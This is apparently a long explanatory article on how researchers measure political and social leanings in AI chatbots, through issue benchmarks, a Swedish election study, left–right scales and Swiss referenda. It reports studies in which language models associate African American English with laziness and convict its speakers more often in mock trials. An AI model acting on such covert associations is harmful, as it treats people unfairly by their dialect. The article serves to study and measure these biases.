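The order doesn't set a test or a passing score, and the two principles can conflict if a grader treats a factual claim as partisan. According to the LessWrong post, reporting the scientific evidence on climate change can make a model look liberal in American politics. An accurate answer about the cause of global warming would satisfy the first principle but could count as left-leaning on a test of the second.

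The order also goes beyond left and right by naming particular ideas. Its main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and its description includes intersectionality and systemic racism. A left–right score can't show whether a model relies on either concept. A model could score near the centre overall and still attribute the racial wealth gap to systemic racism, while another could score well to the left because of its answers on taxes and guns without ever using the idea.

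## What do AI systems say about race, climate and gender?

Scoring each issue separately avoids mixing a chatbot's stance on systemic racism with its stances on taxes and guns. Two large studies do this using ordinary writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, which can reveal a chatbot's default stance.

### Default stances in English

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) started from 1.77 million prompts that people had typed into chatbots. They used GPT-4 to find about 32,000 that concerned politics, grouped the similar ones and drew 212 issues from the groups. They also made 3,916 templates from the prompts that asked for help with writing, replacing the subject of each with a blank. They kept the users' spelling, so one template is "write me a poeem about", followed by the issue.

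Each issue comes in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The neutral version measures the default stance, because it names a topic without specifying a side. Combining the issue versions with the templates makes about 2.49 million prompts, but the researchers used only 1,000 of the templates in their tests.

Llama 3.1 70B then labels each text from 1 to 5. A text gets 1 if it presents only the favourable side, 3 if it is neutral or balanced, and 5 if it presents only the unfavourable side. Labels 2 and 4 are for texts that overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other, and refusals have their own label. The full instructions, printed in a preprint of *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), describe label 2 as about 90 per cent favourable and label 3 as roughly balanced, so a text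 that is 70 per cent favourable has no obvious label. When the researchers compared Llama's labels with those of human readers, most of its errors were between texts that present only one side and texts that mostly favour that side. It almost never confused support with opposition.

A model has a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue get the same label. All ten models had one on between 156 and 180 of the 212 issues (74 to 85 per cent). "Neutral" counts as a clear stance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had the highest total, usually wrote balanced texts on 69 of its 180 issues. Excluding neutral stances and the rare refusals, the models took a side on 91 to 111 issues (43 to 52 per cent). Some of these aren't political disputes, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies.

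The 50 per cent rule can also miss a leaning. If 45 per cent of a model's texts get label 1 and another 45 per cent get label 2, neither label reaches half, even though 90 per cent of the texts favour the same side.

The more often the models wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often they wrote purely unfavourable ones when asked to, with a correlation of −0.58 across issues. So a default stance can make a chatbot less useful to people with the opposing view, a problem Anthropic's paired prompts are designed to detect. The researchers tested these models in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be easier to steer.

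### Default stances in Swedish

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from online quizzes that match voters with parties and added 10 of its own. It combined these 107 issues with 77 of the IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish, and again made three versions of each prompt. Six models produced about 148,000 texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them. Gemini did well on the English texts in IssueBench, but the planned human check of its Swedish labels isn't finished.

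The table shows how many of the 107 issues each model usually supported, or usually treated in a balanced way, in response to the neutral prompts.

| Model | Usually supportive | Usually balanced | No clear default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 |
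| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model usually opposed any of the proposals. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Neutral prompts in the Swedish study contain a proposal, whereas those in IssueBench name a topic. The Swedish study's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a chatbot that argues for the euro may only be following instructions. Bruinsma and colleagues accept that wording may have contributed, and warn that supporting a proposal isn't the same as leaning left or right.

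Grok's results are harder to explain in this way. To compare models, the researchers gave each text a score from +2 for pure support to −2 for pure opposition, and averaged the scores. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its score is

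(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. On a proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which covers changes of legal gender, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. The other models therefore tended to support both proposals, even though one would extend legal recognition and the other would take some away.

These two scores allow a rough separation of agreeing with the wording from leaning to one side. The average of the two scores measures agreement with whatever the prompt proposes. It is 0.81 for the other five models and 0.73 for Grok, which is nearly the same. Half the difference between the scores measures the leaning, with positive numbers for the liberal side:

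- other five models: (0.83 − 0.79) / 2 = 0.02
- Grok: (−0.46 − 1.92) / 2 = −1.19

By this calculation, Grok has a clear conservative leaning on legal gender and the others have almost none on average. But the calculation uses only two proposals, and they aren't exact opposites, because someone could want to repeal the Act and replace it with a more liberal one.

Grok also stood apart on migration and crime. It scored +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, compared with −0.03 for the others, and +1.40 on allowing prison sentences for children, compared with +0.63. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects these results with Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own politics. The study didn't test what caused the difference. Grok-3-mini,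 an older and smaller model, differed only slightly from the other models in IssueBench, but IssueBench also used a different language and different issues and prompts.

The "middle ground" in that title doesn't have to mean support for centrist policies, and neither does a middle position on the Political Compass. The researchers coded every party as +1, +2, −1 or −2 on each issue, so a chatbot that always wrote balanced texts would be at least one point away from every party on every issue. The five models other than Grok were on average between 1.45 and 1.82 points from each of the eight parties. The Social Democrats were nominally the closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

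### Race

American debates about race are often between colour-blindness and the structural view that institutions such as housing and schools keep producing unequal results even when few people in them are prejudiced. Intersectionality is one ideology that includes the structural view.

The items that researchers use to score AI systems rarely separate colour-blind from intersectional views of race. In IssueBench, racism and racial discrimination were among the five issues on which GPT-4o mini most consistently wrote purely negative texts. A colour-blind conservative and an intersectional activist would both condemn racism, so this result doesn't show which of them the model resembles. None of the 107 Swedish issues is about race. The affirmative action question in Stray and colleagues' approval survey is more useful because the two would disagree about it, but it measures only an attitude.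 To measure beliefs, a test would need questions about what causes racial inequality, like those in the race codebook that Joseph and colleagues use for tweets.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared what language models said openly about African Americans with how they judged speakers of African American English. They put a tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability of different next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then recorded the probabilities for a version in standard American English, which began "I am so happy". If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the first version and 0.001 after the second, for example, the model associated laziness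 with the dialect.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 such pairs and on unpaired tweets. When they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives the models associated most strongly with them were all positive, but those most strongly associated with speakers of the dialect were all negative. Three of the five adjectives that the older models associated most strongly with the dialect ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

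These associations affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Training on human feedback, a part of post-training, seems to have changed only the open statements. Hofmann and colleagues rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The average for open statements rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. The average for the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but larger models showed a similar split, with less open prejudice and more prejudice against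 the dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the problem had persisted in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. They had the models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated the tweets in African American English as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap grew when a model was given both versions side by side, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

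Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger. Models may have learned to be careful when a prompt names a group of people but not when it names a dialect, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier finding that models speak well of African Americans when asked openly. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but less reliably when it compared them side by side. The models they tested are from 2024, so the size of the gap in current systems is uncertain.

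Hofmann and colleagues conclude that language models reproduce a "colour-blind" racist ideology, meaning that the models avoid racial language while still holding negative beliefs about racial groups. Joseph and colleagues use "colour-blindness" for a set of ideas that people state openly, such as opposition to affirmative action. The dialect experiments are fairly good evidence of colour-blindness in Hofmann's sense but not in Joseph's, because a model could associate the dialect with laziness and still write essays that blame institutions for racial inequality.

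When a chatbot associates a dialect with laziness, the association resembles a belief about the people who speak it, but that belief doesn't appear in what the chatbot writes. An ideology network built from the chatbot's essays about race would miss it, as would a left–right score. Finding it requires a separate test of how the chatbot treats people.

### Climate

People disagree about whether the climate is changing, what is causing it and what governments should do. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* (Hamilton, Hartter and colleagues, 2015) combined 35 US surveys from 2010 to 2015. More than half of the respondents said climate change was happening now and human activity was the main cause. About 30 to 40 per cent accepted that the climate was changing but thought the causes were mainly natural. *The social anatomy of climate change denial in the United States*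 (Gounaridis and Newell, 2024) used Twitter data to estimate that 14.8 per cent of Americans don't believe in climate change at all.

None of these beliefs determines which policies a person will support. Two people who accept that humans are warming the planet can disagree about a carbon tax because one values market freedom more. Someone who thinks the causes are natural may still like solar power because it is cheap.

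*Climate change belief systems across political groups in the United States* (Lee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how such ideas are connected. The study combined 15 national surveys, with 16,742 respondents in total, and built a network of 15 questions. Three cover beliefs, such as whether humans cause global warming, and three cover policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide. Others cover the risk of harm, how worried people are and what they have done in response.

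The edges are partial correlations, which measure how closely two answers go together once the other answers are taken into account. With only one other answer, z, the partial correlation between x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose that belief in human causes and support for regulation have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and correlations of 0.6 and 0.7, respectively, with worry. Their partial correlation, controlling for worry, is then (0.5 − 0.42) / 0.57, or about 0.14, so most of the apparent link between them disappears. Lee and colleagues controlled for all the other questions at once and set the weakest edges to zero.

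Worry about global warming was the most central node in the actual data. Its betweenness, measured here as the number of shortest paths that pass through it, was about 59, compared with 9 for the expected harm to people in the United States. We can't tell from the surveys whether worry causes the other opinions or results from them. The multi-level model, which consists of values, attitudes, beliefs and rationalizations, also has no obvious place for an emotion like worry, though Homer-Dixon's cognitive-affective maps could easily include it.

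Republicans and Democrats gave very different answers, but their networks had similar structures. On a scale where 0 means identical networks and 1 is the largest difference in the study, the average distance was 0.34 between the two parties' networks and 0.27 between networks of the same party from different surveys. A network whose nodes are questions can therefore look similar for people on opposite sides. ResIN and the multi-level model avoid this problem by giving opposing answers separate nodes.

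The climate items used to test AI systems are mostly about policies. GPT-4o mini's texts about reducing carbon emissions were among its most consistently favourable in IssueBench. The Swedish study has 15 proposals on climate, environment and energy, including taxes on meat and flights, a ban on uranium mining and subsidies for nuclear power. None of them is about the causes of climate change. The main disagreements between models that Bruinsma and colleagues describe are about migration, crime and gender, so Grok's conservative leaning on those issues may not extend to climate.

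Some tests deliberately leave out factual beliefs. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) made models choose between two sides of 107 American controversies, which they defined as matters of opinion. In 38.6 per cent of model–issue combinations, the model chose the same side at least 95 per cent of the time. But the models often changed sides when the prompt included human-written arguments. A chatbot that searches the web before answering a question about a carbon tax may therefore take its stance partly from the articles it finds.

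Researchers need to ask a chatbot directly whether human activity causes warming, rather than infer its answer from its favourable essays on emission cuts. In people, support for emission cuts and belief in human-caused warming go together to some extent. But Lee and colleagues found these links among Americans, many of whom worry about the climate, and there is no evidence that they hold in a language model. The direct question would also be easier to score than a policy question, since the scientific evidence supports one answer.

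### Gender

Research on gender ideology has concentrated on work and family. In a 2009 review of survey research, the sociologists Shannon Davis and Theodore Greenstein define gender ideology as how far people support dividing paid work and family responsibilities into separate spheres for men and women. Views range from the traditional, that men should earn the money and women should run the home, to the egalitarian, that both should do both. Disputes about legal gender and pronouns are a separate issue, since a person can hold egalitarian views about housework while opposing a third legal gender.

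Researchers have asked AI systems few useful questions about work and family. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether women should have the same rights as men. All nine answered yes to all three wordings of the question, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Many people with traditional views of the family would also say yes, because they believe men and women have different roles but equal rights.

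The Swedish study has a better item, a proposal to divide parental leave benefits equally between the parents. People who favour equal rights disagree about this, since some want families to decide for themselves. The paper doesn't report the models' scores on it. Even this item measures only an attitude, while surveys of people also cover beliefs, such as whether young children suffer when their mothers have jobs. A chatbot's answer to that question could affect the advice it gives to parents.

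The evidence on gender identity comes mainly from the Swedish proposals about legal gender. Grok leaned conservative on these, while the other models tended to agree with whatever the prompt proposed. The responses show attitudes to laws, but not whether a model treats gender as fixed by biology or as something that can differ from a person's sex, which is the belief that many of the arguments depend on. People may also oppose a third legal gender for different reasons, such as believing that only two genders exist or that the state should stop recording gender altogether.

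One of the clearest default stances in IssueBench was on inclusive language. GPT-4o mini wrote almost only favourable texts about "the use of gender-inclusive language", an issue that divides Americans. It did the same for "gender diversity", but that result is hard to interpret because the phrase could refer to transgender people or to the number of women on company boards.

The researchers also removed 39 groups of very toxic prompts when they built IssueBench, including one of hostile messages about gay and transgender people. That was reasonable for a test of ordinary writing tasks, but it means the results don't show what stance a chatbot takes when the user is openly hostile.

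### Levels that the items reach

Most of these items measure attitudes. The texts that chatbots write in response often also contain values, beliefs and reasons, but the labels record only which side a text favours. An essay that supports emission cuts because they protect poor countries gets the same label as one that supports the cuts because they create jobs at home.

| Issue | Level measured | Level left unmeasured |
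|---|---|---|
| Race: policy and discrimination | Attitudes, such as opposition to racism and views on affirmative action | Beliefs about the causes of racial inequality, and the values and rationalizations behind them |
| Race: dialect | Associations with speakers, which resemble unstated beliefs | Values, attitudes and rationalizations |
| Climate | Attitudes to emission cuts, taxes and energy sources | Belief in human causation, values such as market freedom, and rationalizations |
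| Gender: home and work | A broad attitude to equal rights | Beliefs about the effects of mothers' employment, and rationalizations |
| Gender: identity | Attitudes to laws on legal gender | Beliefs about what gender is, and the values and rationalizations behind them |
| Gender: inclusive language | Attitude to its use | Values, beliefs about its effects, and rationalizations |

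## What does a single left–right score hide?

A left–right score averages over attitudes, so two systems can get the same score even if they would answer a particular question very differently. Suppose two chatbots get one yes/no question on each of six issues: taxes, guns, policing, abortion, climate and transgender athletes. Researchers count a conservative answer as +1, a liberal answer as −1 and a refusal as 0. If the first chatbot gives conservative answers on taxes, guns and policing and liberal ones on the other three, and the second refuses to take a side on any of them, both score zero.

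A third chatbot could score zero because it favours a compromise on every issue. If the questions allow only yes or no, it has to reject some liberal proposals and some conservative ones for going too far, and its answers may match the first chatbot's.

### Centrists and mixtures among voters

Political scientists face the same problem with voters. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers. Centrists hold middling views on most issues. A centrist might oppose raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as conservative, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as liberal. Others hold real views that don't fit the left–right scale, such as wanting to raise taxes to fund Social Security but also repeal Medicare. The rest pay little attention and answer more or less at random.

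Fowler and colleagues fitted a model with all three types to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans from 2012 to 2018. In this model, the probability that someone answers yes to a question is:

- logistic(a(θ − b)) for people on the left–right line, as in the item response model described earlier
- λ (lambda) for people with idiosyncratic views, where each question has its own λ but everyone of this type shares it
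- 0.5 for inattentive people

The method then estimates which type best explains each person's answers. Summarizing the results, Fowler (2022) reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans fit the left–right line and that most of them are moderates.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, argue that the method is biased towards finding people who fit the line. Everyone with idiosyncratic views shares one set of λs, so that type can represent only one unusual combination of views. Suppose a survey has two economic and two social questions, and the λs give this type a 0.1 probability of a conservative answer to each economic question and 0.9 to each social one. A libertarian gives conservative economic answers and liberal social ones, which this type would produce with a probability of only 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A centrist on the line might have a 0.6 probability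 of a conservative answer to each economic question and 0.4 to each social one, and so would give the libertarian's answers with a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. For the inattentive type, the probability is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The method would therefore tend to class the libertarian as a moderate.

Broockman and Lauderdale found this pattern both in simulated data and in the surveys that Fowler and colleagues had used. Their argument shows that we can't use this method to find out how many voters are centrists, but it doesn't establish the number either.

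Other evidence also suggests that a score near the middle can reflect a mixture of liberal and conservative views. In *A Political Spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) had 508 Americans place themselves on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative, first in general and then on 13 separate issues. These graded answers distinguish a centrist from someone with strong views in both directions. People near the middle of the general scale varied more from issue to issue than people near the ends. Having less room to vary near the ends could explain part of this difference, but simulations suggested that it could not explain all of it. Some people in the middle were still consistent centrists.

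The other evidence comes from a Blue Rose Research survey that asked voters to describe the party they wanted in their own words. *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation* (Morris, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of self-described moderates asked for an ideologically moderate party. This evidence is weaker, because a person can hold centrist views and still describe a party by what it would do about prices.

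### The same models beside legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues apply the idea of mixtures to AI systems, arguing that language models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different issues offset each other. They first show how much a model's score depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Material | Models | Position of the models |
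|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 42 | Mostly between the two parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases since 2006 | 40 | From near the centre to beyond the most liberal justices |
| 60,000 voters | 46 survey questions | 41 | All on the Democratic side, many close to strong Democrats |

On the voters' scale, the average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. Even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

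The models' left–right order changes between the two comparisons. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the most conservative models when compared with members of Congress and one of the most liberal when compared with voters. The reverse is true of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. A different standard of comparison could explain why the same models look moderate in one case and liberal in the other, but not why their order changes. The votes and the survey answers therefore seem to measure partly different things.

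One likely reason is that a short description of a bill or court case often doesn't make clear which side is the conservative one. On court cases, the models sided with each party's appointees about equally often. A model scored alongside the justices may land near the center because its votes have little political pattern. An extreme position can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, is among the three most liberal models when scored alongside members of Congress. But when Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options on a set of bills, its votes agreed with one another no better than chance.

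The map of Congress also has a second dimension, which Aldahoul and colleagues associate with civil rights and social justice. They describe most models as more liberal on it than the typical Democrat. That would matter for race, but they are inconsistent about which end of the dimension is liberal, so the finding needs checking.

### Profiles by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues grouped the 2022 survey questions into eight issues and gave each its own scale, with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The table adds a plain average of the eight scores for four models and the median voter.

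| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
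| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Plain average | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The two Claude models have almost the same average, close to the median voter's, but only Sonnet is more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns. Haiku is well to the right of the median voter on immigration and close to strong Democrats on abortion, where Sonnet leans conservative. Mistral Large is liberal on health care, immigration and abortion, and its average of −0.04 does not show that it is conservative on policing.

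Although an average can hide a good deal, the results mostly suggest that strong positions don't offset each other. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 per cent are to the right of the average strong Republican. In the 2022 results, 29 of the 39 models don't pass that Republican average on any issue. Mistral Large doesn't pass it on policing either. The typical model is liberal on all but one or two issues.

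A model that gives the liberal answer to every question on an issue scores to the left of the average strong Democrat, because some strong Democrats answer some of the questions differently. This is probably why 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score on health care, −0.21. Such a score shows that a model's yes/no answers are all liberal, not that it would defend an extreme policy.

The 2024 survey, which used different questions, gives some idea of which exceptions last. Five models were to the right of the average strong Republican on guns in 2022: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 3, Grok 4, Phi 4 and Phi 3.5 MoE. On a combined set of questions about guns and policing in 2024, four of them were again to the right of that average, and Sonnet scored 0.99. Other exceptions disappeared. Sonnet's score on abortion fell from 0.70 to −0.21, and Mistral Large scored −0.28 on guns and policing. A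 profile based on a handful of questions can therefore be as fragile as an overall score.

On climate, only four of the 39 models were to the right of the median voter in 2022, and none scored above 0.37. The eight issues don't include race or gender identity, though they do include the related issues of policing and abortion.

European data had already shown mixed profiles. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 239 policy statements from online quizzes for voters in seven countries. They counted a model's answer only if it was the clear majority across 30 repeated answers and stayed the same when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer options. The answer also had to flip when they negated or reversed the statement, so a model that agreed with everything would fail.

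The larger models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, matched left-wing parties best overall. They favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society. They also favoured law and order, which is more typical of the right, and took no consistent side on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that these models have political biases but not a consistent political worldview. The law-and-order result is less certain than the others because the three people who sorted the statements by issue agreed least about that category. These models are old, but Aldahoul and colleagues found similar unevenness across issues in newer ones.

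### The same net lean in real conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether the differences appear in ordinary use. They took 1,019 political conversations that Americans had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models then judged whether each answer was conservative, neutral or liberal.

| Model | Conservative (%) | Neutral (%) | Liberal (%) | Liberal minus conservative |
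|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 | +7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 | +14.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 | +23.5 |

Grok and the older GPT models had almost the same net lean, but Grok took a side much more often. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. This pattern is closer to the opening example than anything in the survey results is.

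The judges' labels are a weak point. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.38. The judges also labelled as conservative 59.4 per cent of Grok's answers to the 66 prompts about Nazi alternate history, and these answers make up roughly a third of all Grok's conservative answers. Much of the apparent balance may therefore depend on how the judges classified fiction about Nazis.

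The newer models differed most from the older GPT models on topics including racial justice, criminal justice and economic inequality. On these topics, the judges usually called the older models' answers neutral and most of the newer models' answers liberal. On environmental policy, nearly all the newer models leaned liberal.

### Variance and the average

To measure how inconsistent a model's positions are with a single number, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer to the 46 survey questions as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance. The average model had a variance of 0.60, close to the 0.61 of strong partisans, while the median voter's was about 0.79. The researchers concluded that models are about as ideologically consistent as strongly partisan voters.

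With this coding, however, the variance contains no information that the average lacks. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square of +1 is 1, and so is the square of −1. If m is the average answer, then

variance = 1 − m².

A variance of 0.60 means that m² is 0.40, so m is about 0.63 or −0.63. About 82 per cent of the answers are then on one side and 18 per cent on the other. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27.

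The variance therefore shows how lopsided the answers are but not which way they lean, and the average already shows both. The variance also can't distinguish centrists from chatbots that mix conservative and liberal views. The first chatbot in the opening example has the highest possible variance, 1, but so would any chatbot that gave three conservative and three liberal answers, including a centrist that rejected three proposals from each side for going too far. The variance would be the same whether the conservative answers were all about guns or spread across every issue.

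The second measure of inconsistency has much the same fault. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted a two-parameter item response model to the answers and used 1 divided by the standard error of each position, treating higher values as a sign of inconsistency. The standard error shows how precisely the answers determine a position. In its usual form, it follows from

1 / SE² = Σ a²P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of a yes at the estimated position θ, and the sum runs over all the questions. The actual answers don't appear in the formula. They affect the result only by determining θ.

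Suppose two chatbots are asked about two proposals that conservatives are more likely to support: a small increase in border spending (a = 2, b = −1) and halving legal immigration (a = 2, b = 1). One chatbot supports the spending and opposes the cut, as a centrist would. The other does the reverse, which is odd. The best-fitting position for both is θ = 0, where the probability of a yes is 0.88 for the spending and 0.12 for the cut. The first chatbot's pair of answers therefore has a probability of 0.78, and the second's has a probability of 0.01. Yet the formula gives 1/SE = 0.92 for both. Aldahoul and colleagues use a version that also accounts for how positions are spread across the population, but it can't separate the two chatbots either.

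This measure mostly reflects how close someone is to the middle of the scale. Scores rise from about 4.5 for strong partisans to 5.4 for weak partisans and 5.6 for the median voter. Aldahoul and colleagues explain this order by the survey's questions being most informative near the middle.

A better measure would use the probability of the whole set of answers at the best position, which is 0.78 for the first chatbot in the example and 0.01 for the second. Researchers could calculate it from the same data. Until they do, the issue profiles are better evidence of mixed positions than either measure of inconsistency.

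### The effect of post-training

Aldahoul and colleagues tested three models before and after post-training. They gave each version the survey ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" listed first, and used its most common answer to each question.

| Model | Move to the left, 2022 survey | Conservative answers before and after (%) | Variance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
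| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 37, 20 | 0.97, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 26, 17 | 0.77, 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 46, 20 | 1.00, 0.63 |

All three models moved towards the average strong Democrat, and in the same direction on the 2024 survey. The shifts for Falcon and Qwen are large compared with the distance of about 7 points between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. This is good evidence that post-training, rather than the original training text alone, produced much of the leaning. But three older models are a small sample, and companies now train their systems differently.

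Aldahoul and colleagues add that post-training seems to organise a model's positions into a more coherent profile. The lower variance isn't separate evidence for this, because it follows from the models' move to the left. When Llama's share of conservative answers fell from 26 to 17 per cent, its answers became more one-sided, so their variance had to fall from 0.77 to about 0.57.

It is also unclear whether the earlier versions had mixed views or only weak preferences. An even split can also result from the order of the options. Before post-training, a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, always chose whichever option came first, so Aldahoul and colleagues left it out. The other three mostly kept their answers when the order changed, so order is unlikely to explain their splits. But a model's most common answer doesn't show whether the model gave it six times out of ten or every time.

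The issue-by-issue results before post-training would be more informative, because the overall shift wouldn't show whether post-training had, for example, removed conservative answers on climate but left those on policing. A company would need to know that to correct the leaning.

### When one number is enough

The left–right axis is still a useful summary, at least in the United States. It accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in voters' answers to the 46 questions, whereas any one axis would account for only about 2 per cent if the questions were unrelated. In Congress, the main axis separates Democrats and Republicans almost completely. Even Joseph and colleagues accept it as a general measure of American ideology.

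People also share an understanding of the axis. Sabin-Miller and colleagues asked participants to rate political statements on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative. Individual ratings varied a good deal, but people on the left and right gave similar ratings on average. Telling participants the speaker's party moved the ratings by only about 3 points, while replacing a centrist statement with a liberal or conservative one moved them by more than 20. People's general placement of themselves on the axis accounted for about 61 per cent of the differences in their average agreement with ten policy positions. Sabin-Miller and colleagues suggest that most people use the axis as a language for communicating their views, rather than as a set of principles from which they derive those views. A score can likewise convey a chatbot's views without explaining its answers.

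A single number works best for a one-sided model. GPT-4o's eight issue scores are all between −0.52 and 0.00, so a reader who knows only that it is close to strong Democrats overall can guess any of them fairly well. The variance of 0.60 suggests that this is fairly typical. A left–right score also summarises the average model better than the median voter, in that guessing the usual side's answer to every question would be right about 82 per cent of the time for the model and 73 per cent for the voter.

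The left–right axis comes from differences between voters, so it may be much less useful for comparing models. Nobody has reported how much of the variation among models the axis captures, and nearly all the models are on the same side of it. On government spending, 29 of the 39 models have the same score, while on abortion the scores range from −0.69 to 1.94. A newspaper choosing between two models would learn little from knowing that both lean left, but it might care a great deal if they disagreed about abortion.

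Scoring each issue separately is an easy improvement, but the scores also have to predict how a model behaves in other settings. Aldahoul and colleagues used such scores to choose the most conservative and most liberal models on each topic for their persuasion experiment. When these models were instructed to argue their side, 60 per cent of the conversations ended on that side. Without the instructions, 50 per cent did, which is no better than chance if every conversation ends on one side or the other.

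## What else can pass for a political leaning?

Scoring each issue separately helps only if a chatbot's answers reflect a political view. The answers can also depend on the kind of question, a tendency to vote No, knowledge of the facts, or the user's language and apparent politics. A left–right score does not distinguish any of these from ideology.

### Questionnaires and referenda

Most left–right scores come from questionnaires. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested whether these scores predict how a model would vote on actual laws. Switzerland suits this test because its citizens vote on federal proposals several times a year and the main parties publish voting recommendations.

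The questionnaire was Smartvote, which matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers to 67 policy questions with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. Each answer counts as 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) or 0 (no), and

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − p)² / 100²),

where a is the model's answer and p is the answer of a party's member. A "yes" and a "rather yes" give an agreement of about 94, while a "yes" and a "rather no" give about 44.

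For the referenda, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote Yes or No. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight. Agreement here is the percentage of votes that matched a party's recommendation.

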